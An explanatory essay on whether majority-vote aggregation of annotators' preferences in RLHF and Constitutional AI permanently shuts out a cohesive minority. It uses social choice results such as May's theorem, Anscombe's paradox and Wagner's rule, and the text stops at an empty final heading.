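# Does majority voting over annotators' preferences shut out a group that is always outvoted?

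## How many people's judgements become one reward model or one set of principles

Companies that build large language models train them partly on the judgements of annotators, most of them paid workers, who read two of a model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Annotators often disagree, but the company needs one model, so it has to combine their judgements into a single standard. The usual ways of doing this favour whichever answer has more support.

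Suppose ten annotators judge answers to personal questions. A user asks whether to take a job far away from ageing parents. Seven annotators prefer a response that focuses on the user's own plans, and three prefer one that focuses on what children owe their parents. It isn't odd for the developer to follow the majority, since one side had to lose. But the same three annotators lose again when the next questions are about lending money to a brother and marrying against a family's wishes. After a thousand such questions, the trained model gives the advice that the seven prefer. Did majority voting shut the three out, or did they just lose a thousand fair votes?

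### From comparisons to a trained model

This example uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, the developer takes a model that only continues text and trains it on written examples until it answers requests. Second, the developer collects comparisons from annotators and uses them to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a request and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Third, the developer has the language model answer many requests, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model the policy at this stage, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

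RLHF is now only one part of training. For mathematics and much programming, developers can check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. Lambert describes RLHF as mainly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to write down, and people can disagree about these without anyone being wrong.

When more than one annotator has judged the same output, the developer aggregates their judgements, for example by majority rule, before training the reward model (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a reward model. This method still has to combine conflicting judgements, because the comparisons come from people who disagree.

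### Two places where numbers decide

When several annotators judge the same item and disagree, the developer can count their answers and record the majority's, which is called the majority label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which released a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the item if those three still differed by more than two points, and otherwise recorded their rounded average.

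Under this rule, if five people give 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2, the recorded answer is 2, the same as if the two dissenters had not answered. If three people give 2, 2 and −2, the whole item is removed. Wang and colleagues took large disagreement as a sign that a task was overly subjective or that annotators had missed something important. The rule is sensible for programming questions, and much of the dataset consists of programming and science. But applied to the question about ageing parents, it would remove either the minority's answer or the whole question.

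Having several people judge every item is expensive, and two influential early projects mostly avoided it. For OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and, to save money, had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), most comparisons also went to one annotator each, and only 10 to 20 per cent of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool used for calibration.

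If each of the thousand family questions goes to one of the ten annotators at random, there is no vote, and about 300 labels will record the minority's preference. If each goes to a random panel of three and the developer keeps the majority label, about 180 will, because only 22 of the 120 possible panels contain two or more of the three dissenters. If all ten annotators vote on every question, no labels will record the minority's preference. Single labelling therefore preserves more of the minority's view than either kind of vote. Even without a vote, though, the majority prevails later, when the developer combines everyone's comparisons into one dataset without regard to who made them (pooled preferences) and fits one reward model to it.

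It is hard to know how the leading companies do this today. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and reports that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

The comparison with an election also has limits. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares RLHF with social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. That theory commonly assumes a fixed set of voters who all rank the same short list of candidates. In RLHF, each annotator sees a small part of the material, few annotators see any given item, and nothing guarantees who judges what. An annotator can therefore be in the minority for years without ever judging the same item as the people who outnumber her.

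### One score per response

The most common reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two responses' scores into the chance that a person prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. The probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between them. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as r(A) − r(B) grows. To train the reward model, the developer adjusts its scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response).

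In the family example with single labelling, 70 per cent of the labels favour the response about the user's own plans. The best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85, because that gap gives the response about plans a 0.7 probability of being preferred. That response therefore scores higher on every question of this kind.

Pooling annotators' preferences discards the record of who preferred which response. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives each annotator i a separate probability Pᵢ of preferring A to B, and defines the pooled win probability as the average over all n annotators, (1/n) ΣPᵢ. The training loss depends on the individual probabilities only through this average. Suppose there are two groups of ten annotators. In the first, seven people always choose A and three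 always choose B. In the second, each person chooses A seven times out of ten. The average is 0.7 in both groups, so the best-fitting scores are the same, even though the same three people lose every time in the first group and everyone loses occasionally in the second. An auditor could not tell from the reward model which group had trained it, and would need the original records, with a name or number attached to each comparison.

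How strongly annotators feel can also be lost. Lambert describes early work in which annotators rated their preferences on an eight-point scale, which developers then reduced to a binary signal for the reward model. A mild preference then counts the same as a serious objection.

Majority voting is a good first description of how a reward model pools preferences, but an imperfect one. The two give the same result when there are only two kinds of response to choose between. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that with more responses, a Bradley–Terry fit whose scores are a linear function of a response's features can fail to return a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. It can even rank one response below another that every annotator liked less. Dong and colleagues focus on another difficulty, which is that pooled preferences can run in a circle (A beats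 B, B beats C, C beats A), and no set of single scores can reproduce that.

One reason developers average annotators' judgements is that they often treat disagreement as error. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the standard pipeline assumes that aggregating conflicting judgements recovers the true signal. Averaging away the three dissenters would be right if they were tired or had misread the question, which is often difficult to rule out. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split might come from one person misreading the post. But error would have to account for a great deal of disagreement. In a dataset with four annotations per pair of responses, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39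 per cent of pairs, after setting aside cases where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. That figure alone doesn't show whether the same people were in the minority each time. Some of the disagreement may also matter little to anyone, since several responses to one prompt can be acceptable, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses.

### Principles in place of comparisons

In this field, a constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. Anthropic introduced the method, Constitutional AI, in 2022 and, according to Lambert, still uses it for its Claude models. In the first part, the model answers a request, then several times criticises its answer against a principle drawn from the list and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the final versions. In the second part, a feedback model receives a request, some of the principles and two responses, and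 picks the response that fits the principles better. The developer then trains the reward model and the policy as before, using these picks instead of annotators' labels.

A written set of principles removes most of the individual comparisons but not the disagreement. If the ten annotators vote seven to three to adopt the principle "prefer the response that supports the user's own plans", that one vote replaces the thousand labels and also covers questions nobody has thought of yet. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that someone must still decide who has input on the constitution and how to put it together. They note that Anthropic's researchers described their first one as assembled "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. If a company writes its own list, it holds no vote and people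 outside the company have no say. If it invites proposals from the public, it needs a rule for choosing among them, and if it adopts whatever most people support, the three annotators are outvoted again. They can at least see that they lost if the company publishes the list.

### Losing, and losing nearly always

This report uses "issue" for any single question that aggregation settles, either a choice between two responses or a decision on a proposed principle, because the same problem arises with both. An issue is contested when the minority group's usual answer differs from the majority's. The opposition rate, the share of all issues that are contested, measures how far apart the two groups are overall.

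Cohesion is the probability that a member of a group gives the group's usual answer. The three annotators in the example have a cohesion of 1 because they always agree with one another. On a two-way choice, a cohesion close to one half would mean that members split almost evenly, so they would hardly count as a group. A persistent minority is a group whose members agree with one another and whom the others outvote on most of the issues that matter to them.

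A person's win rate is the share of issues on which the adopted answer matches her own, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which issues are counted. Suppose ten annotators vote on every issue, and three of them disagree with the other seven on 20 per cent of issues and agree with them on the rest. Each of the three then wins on 80 per cent of all issues but on none of the contested ones.

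"Exclusion" can mean several different things, the simplest being absence from the annotator pool. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the company chose them partly for their agreement with its own researchers. People who depend on a model but never get to label anything have no influence on the vote. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that the people with a stake in a system are typically not its annotators. The natural remedy for this kind of exclusion is to recruit more widely.

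Being outvoted is different from being left out of the annotator pool. Everyone who votes loses sometimes, and few people would call that exclusion if different people lost from one issue to the next.

Always being outvoted falls between the two. The three annotators are in the pool, and their comparisons count as much as anyone else's, but they lose on every contested issue. Recruiting more widely does not help them, because a representative pool from a population that splits seventy to thirty will split the same way. The losses can also add up for one user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the case of a user whose tastes in formality, level of detail and communication style are all in the minority, so the model she gets is wrong for her on all three.

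Annotators who are always outvoted can also end up being removed. Coyne lists removing annotators who give too many unexpected responses as one of a developer's options, and a member of a persistent minority will give many such responses. Coyne also mentions a common defence of majority rule, that it gives even the losers a reason to accept the result, particularly when there are many votes over a range of issues and they have other chances to be in the majority. The three annotators have no such chances on contested issues.

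## The view that majority voting shuts out a group that keeps losing

On this view, majority voting can exclude a group even if no single vote is unfair. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) imagine 100 citizens voting on three proposals. The 55 citizens in group A want all three to pass and the 45 in group B want all three to fail, so all three pass. Adding more proposals would not help group B, because group A would win those votes too. Casella and colleagues call group B "effectively disenfranchised" because the results are the same as if only group A could vote.

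They define a minority as a relatively small group whose preferences differ systematically from everyone else's. Its members may share a race or a religion but don't have to, and the group can make up 45 per cent of the population. The three annotators who lose on the family questions fit this definition, whatever their reasons for agreeing with one another.

### The same tallies with different losers

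Suppose the ten annotators vote on ten of the family questions, and every vote goes 7 to 3. In one version the losers rotate. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 lose the first question, annotators 2, 3 and 4 lose the second, and so on until annotators 10, 1 and 2 lose the tenth, so everyone wins seven times. In the other version annotators 1, 2 and 3 lose all ten votes to the other seven.

| | Rotating losers | Fixed losers |
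|---|---|---|
| Result of every vote | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 |
| Wins for annotators 1, 2 and 3 | 7 each | 0 each |
| Wins for annotators 4 to 10 | 7 each | 10 each |
| Average wins per annotator | 7 | 7 |
| Results that annotators 1, 2 and 3 could have reversed together | 5 | 0 |

The averages match for a reason that has nothing to do with these particular numbers. Let N people vote on K issues, each a choice between two answers. Draw a grid with a row for each person and a column for each issue, and write 1 in a cell if that person was on the winning side of that issue and 0 if not. The sum of a row is one person's wins, and the sum of a column is the number of people who won that issue. Adding up all the rows gives the same total as adding up all the columns, because the cells are the same. Dividing that total by N × K gives

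(1/N) Σ wᵢ = (1/K) Σ mⱼ

where wᵢ is person i's win rate over all issues and mⱼ is the share of people on the winning side of issue j. The average win rate equals the average size of the majority, whoever the losers are. If annotators judge different numbers of items, the equality still holds as long as each annotator counts in proportion to the items she judged and each item in proportion to the people who judged it.

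A developer who keeps only the tallies can therefore work out the average win rate but not how wins are spread across people. The tallies do limit how many people can lose every vote. If the same ten people split 7 to 3 on each of ten votes, there are thirty losses in total, so at most three people can lose all ten votes. The same tallies could also result from each person losing three times.

The usual checks on annotation quality also fail to distinguish a fixed minority from a rotating one. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, two standard measures of agreement among annotators, depend on how many people gave each answer to each item, not on who they were. If the same answers win in both versions, the scores are identical. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, objects to these measures because developers can raise them by removing annotators who disagree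 with the others. The fixed minority is especially exposed to this, because removing annotators 1, 2 and 3 produces perfect agreement if they always lose, whereas no three removals would do so if the losers rotate.

Casella and colleagues' comparison with a system in which only the majority votes needs some care here, because removing any three people, winners or losers, would leave a 7 to 3 result unchanged. By that test, no group of three matters in either version. It is more revealing to ask what three people could have changed by voting together for the other answer. When the losers are fixed, annotators 1, 2 and 3 not only never win but also have no influence by this test, because they had already voted for the other answer every time. When the losers rotate, all three are on the winning side of five questions, and by switching together they would have turned each of those results into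 a 6 to 4 vote the other way.

Most populations fall between these extremes. In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), with a diagram corrected in a separate *Erratum*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller compared two kinds of electorate, both split 60 to 40 on each of two issues. Where the divisions reinforce each other, 55 per cent of people win both votes, 35 per cent lose both, and 10 per cent win one. Where the divisions cut across each other, 35 per cent win both, 15 per cent lose both, and 50 per cent win one. The average win rate is 60 per cent in both electorates, but more than twice as many people lose both votes when the divisions reinforce each other.

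Pluralist theorists of democracy thought that certain patterns of preference made a political system stable. Miller pointed out that social choice theory associates largely the same patterns with unstable majority decisions. This tension also matters for reward models. If more than half of the annotators share one consistent ranking of the responses, the majority's preferences can't form the kind of cycle that Dong and colleagues worry about, but the minority loses whenever it disagrees with that ranking.

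None of this shows that a permanent majority exists in any given case. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that a single majority and a single minority are guaranteed only when there is one issue with two options. Several issues are likely to produce several different majorities. Showing that a group is shut out therefore requires evidence about which annotators vote together, which the tallies cannot provide.

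### A group whose members sometimes break ranks

Real groups are less uniform than the three annotators. Let c be a minority's cohesion and d the opposition rate, and suppose the majority's answer always wins.

On an uncontested issue, a member wins if she gives her group's usual answer, which has probability c. On a contested issue, she wins only if she departs from it, which has probability 1 − c. Her expected win rate over all issues is

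(1 − d)c + d(1 − c)

With c and d both at 0.9, this is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. Other values give quite different pictures:

| Cohesion c | Opposition rate d | Member's win rate, all issues | Member's win rate, contested issues | Wins for the group's usual answer, contested issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 74% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
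| 0.9 | 0.9 | 18% | 10% | 0% |

The overall win rate varies mostly with how often the two groups happen to agree, while the last column stays at zero for every value of d.

At a cohesion of 0.9, a member of the minority wins 10 per cent of contested issues, but she wins them by disagreeing with her own group, so they shouldn't count as concessions to it. A developer could accurately report that minority members matched the final label on a tenth of contested items even if the group's view had never prevailed.

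When the opposition rate d is below one half, members of a more cohesive group have a higher win rate over all issues but a lower one on contested issues. The overall rate rises because they more reliably join the majority where the two groups agree. With d at 0.2, raising cohesion from 0.9 to 1 increases the overall win rate from 74 to 80 per cent and cuts the contested rate from 10 per cent to zero, so the overall rate can improve even as the group becomes shut out of contested issues.

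The assumption that the majority always prevails is a slight simplification. If the other seven annotators also vote against their group's usual answer a tenth of the time, each independently, the minority's usual answer wins about 7 per cent of contested issues, with ties settled by a coin toss. Among 100 annotators split 70 to 30, with the same cohesion in both groups, the minority's answer would get 34 votes on average and would practically never win. Adding annotators per item reduces the noise that gave the minority its only chance of winning.

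### When most people lose most votes

The damage from counting issue by issue need not stop at a minority. In 1976 the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe showed that most voters can be on the losing side most of the time, even though the larger side wins every vote. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters and three issues. Here is their pattern with three questions about an AI model's style:

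| Annotator | Short answers? | Formal tone? | Extra warnings? | Votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Result | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | |

The developer builds a model that is terse, formal and full of warnings. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 each dislike two of its three features. If the five annotators then voted between this model and one with the opposite style on all three features, and each chose the model with more features she liked, the opposite model would win 3 to 2.

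In Anscombe's example, five people vote on three questions. Two of them win every vote and the other three win only one each, so most people are in the minority on most questions. The average win rate is still 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent, the same as the average size of the majority. The user with several minority tastes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* therefore need not be unusual.

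Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, found that if the winning side contains at least three quarters of the voters on average, the people who lose most of the issues cannot be a majority. This is because if more than half of the people each won less than half of the issues, the average win rate would be below ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, even if everyone else won every issue. The average win rate equals the average share of voters on the winning side, so that share would also be below three quarters.

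Even when a large majority decides each issue, the same minority can lose every time. If 100 annotators split 75 to 25 on every issue, with the same 25 people always losing, the average majority is exactly three quarters, so Wagner's condition holds and Anscombe's paradox does not arise. The condition only rules out cases where most of the annotators are outvoted on most issues.

Wagner's *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984) gives a more general result, which shows how large an average majority is enough to protect a smaller group. For any two fractions α and β between 0 and 1, if the winning side averages at least 1 − αβ of the voters, then no more than a share β of the voters can lose more than a share α of the issues. Setting both fractions to one half gives the three-quarters rule. The proof again works by counting losses. If more than a share β of the voters each lost more than a share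 α of the issues, then more than αβ of the cells in the grid would be losses, but an average majority of at least 1 − αβ allows at most αβ.

To be sure that no more than 5 per cent of annotators lose more than half the time, a developer needs the winning side to average at least 97.5 per cent of the vote. Few contested questions about values will produce that much agreement. The problem gets worse as the group shrinks. A fixed 5 per cent can lose every vote while the average majority is 95 per cent, which most developers would take as a sign of success.

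*The Price of Majority Support* (2022) suggests an answer to Anscombe's paradox that has the same limit. It considers only packages of decisions that a majority would support as a whole, and chooses the one closest to the issue-by-issue results. This helps annotators 1, 2 and 3 in the style example, but not the three annotators in the family example, because a majority of seven already supports the entire package.

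### When some issues matter more than others

In 2025, Baharav and colleagues extended Wagner's rule, which counts every issue equally, to voters who care about different things. Each voter divides a total weight of 1 among the issues according to how much each one matters to her. The majority on an issue is the side with more weight on it, even if that side has fewer people. Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities, added up over all issues, hold at least three quarters of the total weight. The proof adds up the same grid by rows and by columns, with weights in the cells instead of ones.

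How well a minority fares can depend heavily on how much weight its members give each issue. The three annotators who oppose the other seven on only two issues out of ten win 80 per cent of all issues. But if each of them places 0.4 of her weight on each contested issue and divides the remaining 0.2 among the other eight, she wins only a fifth of what she cares about under an ordinary head count. If the seven spread their weight evenly over the ten issues, the three hold more weight on each contested issue, 1.2 against 0.7, and would win a count by weight.

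Casella and colleagues also use differences in strength of feeling to make a second argument, based on efficiency instead of fairness. This argument matters because defenders of majority voting have a good reply to the complaint about equality. Choosing the larger side on every issue produces the most wins, so no other rule yields a higher average win rate. If every win were worth the same to everyone, helping the minority would always lower the total.

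In their example, some wins are worth more than others. On the third proposal, each of the 55 citizens in group A gains 1 if it passes, and each of the 45 in group B gains 3 if it fails. Passing it produces a total gain of 55 and blocking it would produce 135, but the majority passes it. Over all three proposals, majority voting produces a total gain of 330. Letting group B win only the third would produce 410. The argument requires comparing one person's gains with another's, which is harder for real annotators than for invented citizens.

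In a legislature, a minority might try to trade votes, giving up something it cares little about for something it cares about a lot. Casella and colleagues show that this fails against a solid majority, because the majority already wins every vote and the minority has nothing to offer it. Any deal that let the minority win would make everyone in the majority worse off, so Casella and colleagues think the voting rule must be explicitly changed. Annotators are in an even weaker position, since they usually work separately and cannot bargain.

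### From voters to annotators

Several researchers have applied this reasoning to AI. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) criticises majority voting for treating an annotator's judgements of different items as independent, when they are often correlated because the same person brings the same outlook to each. In terms of the grid, majority voting combines the labels in each column and discards the rows.

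*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measures how well each annotator agreed with the majority labels across all the items she had judged. On whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is the right kind of measurement for the question, but it covers only half of it. Annotators can score low because they share a different view or because they are individually careless, and only those who share a view form a persistent minority.

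*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies the closest formal counterpart to the ten-person example. The Moral Machine was an online study in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers had proposed representing each participant's preferences as a vector, a list of numbers for how much each feature of an outcome counts, and then averaging the vectors to get one set of preferences for the car. Feffer and colleagues asked what share of contested cases a uniform minority would win under this method.

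Their answer depends on the angle between the two groups' vectors. Under their assumptions about which cases arise, the opposition rate is that angle divided by 180 degrees. The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors but closer to the majority's. The minority wins a share of contested cases equal to the angle between the majority's vector and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. A minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of contested cases if the groups disagree on half of all cases, about 21 per cent if they disagree on two thirds, and about 13 per cent if they disagree on five sixths. The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and its share of contested cases shrinks as the groups disagree more.

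The minority still does better under averaging than under majority voting, where it would win no contested cases. Feffer and colleagues also found that the majority can cancel this advantage by exaggerating. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that puts the average exactly where it wants it, and whenever the two groups settle into a stable pair of fixed reports, the majority wins every contested case. The result about exaggeration matters less for paid annotators, who seldom know how others are voting, while the result for honest reports doesn't depend on anyone voting strategically.

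Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if the same 51 per cent agree in every round, they make 100 per cent of the decisions under majority voting. To test proportional rules, which would give smaller groups some of the decisions, they trained a separate model on each country's Moral Machine answers and had these models vote on new dilemmas. The voters in this setting are AI models, which can vote on any number of issues, so a fixed majority could decide a very large number of cases.

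*The Consensus Trap* makes the strongest claim, calling majority voting over annotators a primary site of demographic discrimination. The arithmetic proves only that a cohesive group can lose every contested issue without showing up in the tallies. Whether that group is a demographic one depends on which annotators agree with each other.

How much this matters also depends on the annotators' role. Coyne separates three possibilities. Annotators might extend the designers' own judgements to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have some authority of their own to decide how a model behaves, like a small legislature. If annotators only extend the designers' judgements, the three who always lose have no complaint about their lack of influence, because no annotator was meant to have any. The complaint has force when annotators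 stand in for a wider public. Coyne notes that if a majority and a minority of annotators have very different preferences, a developer who treats annotators as a source of evidence or as an authority may have reason to weight their answers by group before combining them.

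## The view that each vote should be judged on its own

Defenders of majority voting judge each decision by how people reached it. In their view, the 7 to 3 result on the question about ageing parents was fair if all ten annotators could vote and every vote counted the same. By the same reasoning, the vote on lending money to a brother was fair, and a thousand such votes would be fair too. Prasad, in *Resolving Majority Rule’s Irrationality*, lists May's theorem, the Rae–Taylor theorem and Condorcet's jury theorem among the standard arguments for majority rule between two options. Political scientists add that people who lose on one matter usually win on another.

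### Equal treatment in a single vote

In 1952 Kenneth May set out four conditions for a rule that chooses between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them as follows:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
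- Positive responsiveness: if A is tied or ahead and someone moves to A, then A wins.

May proved that majority rule meets all four conditions and that no other rule does. Anonymity means that only the number of votes for each response matters. With ten annotators, a 5 to 5 vote must be a tie, because if everyone switched sides, the count would stay the same but neutrality would require the result to reverse. Positive responsiveness means that A wins as soon as one annotator moves to it from a tie, and keeps winning as more join. So A wins with six or more votes and, by neutrality, loses with four or fewer.

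Any other rule violates at least one of the conditions. Keeping a model's current style unless seven of the ten annotators want a change violates neutrality, because it gives that style an advantage. Discarding every comparison on which fewer than eight annotators agree violates positive responsiveness, because one annotator switching sides in a tied vote would not change the result. Giving extra weight to the three annotators who keep losing violates anonymity.

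May's theorem doesn't assume that people vote independently, so a group that votes together is no counterexample to it. But the theorem covers only one issue at a time. A developer could give any annotator extra weight after she has lost several votes. This looks like favouritism within a single vote, but it treats everyone alike over the whole series, because anyone with the same record would get the same weight. Anonymity excludes this rule only if it has to hold in each vote separately, which is the point in dispute. A defender of judging each vote on its own can still reply that an annotator whose vote counts for less today has a complaint about today's vote, whatever happened before.

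The restriction to two options matters less for labelling, because annotators mostly compare responses in pairs. With three or more responses, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dasgupta and Maskin nevertheless show that whenever some voting rule can satisfy six conditions, including anonymity, neutrality and resistance to strategic voting, majority rule is the only one that does. Prasad instead interprets majority rule as majority consent, for example by letting people approve as many options as they like.

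### The best chance of being on the winning side

*Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (Rae, 1969) compares the rules that a committee could adopt before its members know what they will vote on. Each rule sets the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. A member is disappointed if she supports a proposal that fails or opposes one that passes. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves Rae's result that a typical member is least likely to be disappointed under simple majority rule, if nobody knows their future preferences and members vote independently.

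If five annotators are each equally likely to prefer either of two responses, one of them is on the winning side when at least two of the other four agree with her. Those four can vote in 16 equally likely ways. Nobody agrees with her in one of these and exactly one person does in four, so she wins in the other 11, or about 69 per cent of the time. If a proposal needed four votes to pass, her chance of getting the result she wants would be 62.5 per cent, and if it needed all five, it would be about 53 per cent.

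For any odd number of annotators n, at even odds, the chance under majority rule is

P(win) = ½ + ½ × P(the other n − 1 annotators split evenly)

When the other annotators split evenly, her vote decides the result. Otherwise their votes settle it, and the result matches her preference half the time. Four people split evenly 6 times in 16, but 100 people do so only about 8 per cent of the time, so with 101 annotators her chance of winning is about 54 per cent. This is not much better than a coin toss, but everyone has the same chance, so over many issues everyone's win rate would settle near 54 per cent and the group would have no persistent minority.

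The three annotators in the family example do not vote independently of one another, and Rae himself noted how a bloc affects the results. Suppose three members of a committee of five first vote among themselves and then all support the side that won. Each of them wins 12 times in 16, because she loses only when both of her partners disagree with her. The other two members can no longer affect the outcome, and they win 8 times in 16. Compared with independent voting, each bloc member gains one win in 16, each outsider loses three, and the average falls.

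Whatever the correlation between votes, majority rule still does best on average if every win is worth the same to everyone, as Schmitz and Tröger (2010) point out in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*. Someone who didn't know which of the ten annotators she would be could expect to win 70 per cent of the family questions on average, but she would have a seven in ten chance of winning them all and a three in ten chance of losing them all. Schmitz and Tröger's model assumes that "no agent is special", meaning that everyone faces the same prospects in advance. An annotator who knows that she belongs to the group of three can learn little about her own prospects from the average.

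Rae also assumed that people care equally about every issue. If they don't, majority rule can fail even for people who don't yet know whether they will be in the majority. Suppose that whenever one of three people disagrees with the other two, she would gain 3 from getting her way and they would gain 1 each from getting theirs. Siding with the two produces a total gain of 2, siding with her produces 3, and tossing a coin produces 2.5 on average. Schmitz and Tröger show that in some cases like this, all three would expect to gain more from a rule that tosses a coin unless everyone agrees than from majority rule.

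The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that total benefit is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to her stake in the decision. But those stakes are hard to find out. Schmitz and Tröger prove that if a rule treats everyone alike, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting her preferences, then the rule can use only the number of people on each side. A defender of majority voting can therefore accept that some annotators care more than others and still prefer a head count, because annotators who are asked how much they care could gain by exaggerating. How serious this problem is depends on whether annotators try to steer the model. Someone who only wants to be paid for the work has little reason to exaggerate.

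Defenders can also point out that other thresholds create favoured groups too. Rae thought that one faction could exploit another under other rules, not just majority rule. Suppose a developer requires eight votes out of ten to change a model's default advice. If the default stresses the user's own plans, the three annotators still can't change it. If it stresses duties to parents, the three can block the other seven from changing it indefinitely.

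### Losing on tone and winning on caution

According to the argument from cross-cutting divisions, constant defeat would be bad but is not common. Suppose annotators 1 to 3 lose every vote on a model's tone, annotators 4 to 6 lose every vote on how cautious it should be, and annotators 7 to 9 lose every vote on length. If there are equally many votes of each kind, each of these nine annotators wins two thirds of the votes, and annotator 10 wins them all. Someone who looked only at the votes on tone would wrongly conclude that annotators 1 to 3 always lose.

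Even a fairly cohesive minority can do well if it seldom disagrees with the majority. By the win-rate formula, a minority member with a cohesion of 0.9 and an opposition rate of 0.1 wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, of issues. A majority member with the same cohesion wins 90 per cent, only eight percentage points more.

The minority's usual answer still wins none of the contested issues, but a defender can reply that the same is true of any outvoted group, including annotators who dislike bullet points. Losing every contested issue therefore shows little until we know how many such issues there are, how much they matter, and whether the same people lose on other subjects too. At an opposition rate of 0.1, the contested issues could be a few disputes about punctuation or every question about family and religion.

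In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Miller suggested that the instability of majority decisions may help to keep a political system stable. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, explains that unstable results give today's losers a reason to keep taking part, and works out how cross-cutting divisions spread wins among voters. For two issues, the average gap between a person's win rate and the overall average is

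2 × (share of people who win both issues) × (1 − average win rate)

This gap is 44 percentage points in the electorate described earlier whose divisions reinforce each other, and 28 points in the one whose divisions cut across each other. Both electorates split 60 to 40 on each issue.

Voting on more issues leaves fewer people always outvoted only if different people are in the minority on different issues. If every vote splits 60 to 40 and a person's view on one issue tells you nothing about her view on the next, 16 per cent of people lose both of two votes, about 6 per cent lose all of three, and about one person in 10,000 loses all of ten. If the same people are in the minority every time, 40 per cent lose every vote, however many there are.

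Miller also shows how people in different minorities can win together. Suppose three annotators vote on tone and on warnings:

| Annotator | Preferred tone | Extra warnings? | Cares more about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal | Yes | Either |
| 2 | Formal | No | Warnings |
| 3 | Informal | Yes | Tone |

Voting on each issue separately gives a formal model with extra warnings, each by 2 votes to 1. But annotators 2 and 3 would both prefer an informal model without the warnings, since each would then get her way on the issue she cares about more. If the annotators vote between whole models, these two can defeat the model that won the separate votes.

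Such a coalition is impossible if the same majority agrees on every issue, as the seven annotators do in the family example. The defender's best answer is that family questions are only one part of training. The seven may well disagree with each other about humour or length, and some of them may then vote with the three. Only evidence about actual annotators can show whether they do.

One of Miller's results offers a partial check. Suppose every annotator judges every pair from a set of responses, and one annotator is outvoted on all of them. The majority's ranking is then the reverse of hers, so it can't contain a cycle. If the majority's preferences do contain a cycle, none of those annotators is outvoted on every pair, but the absence of a cycle doesn't show that one of them is.

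### Questions with a right answer

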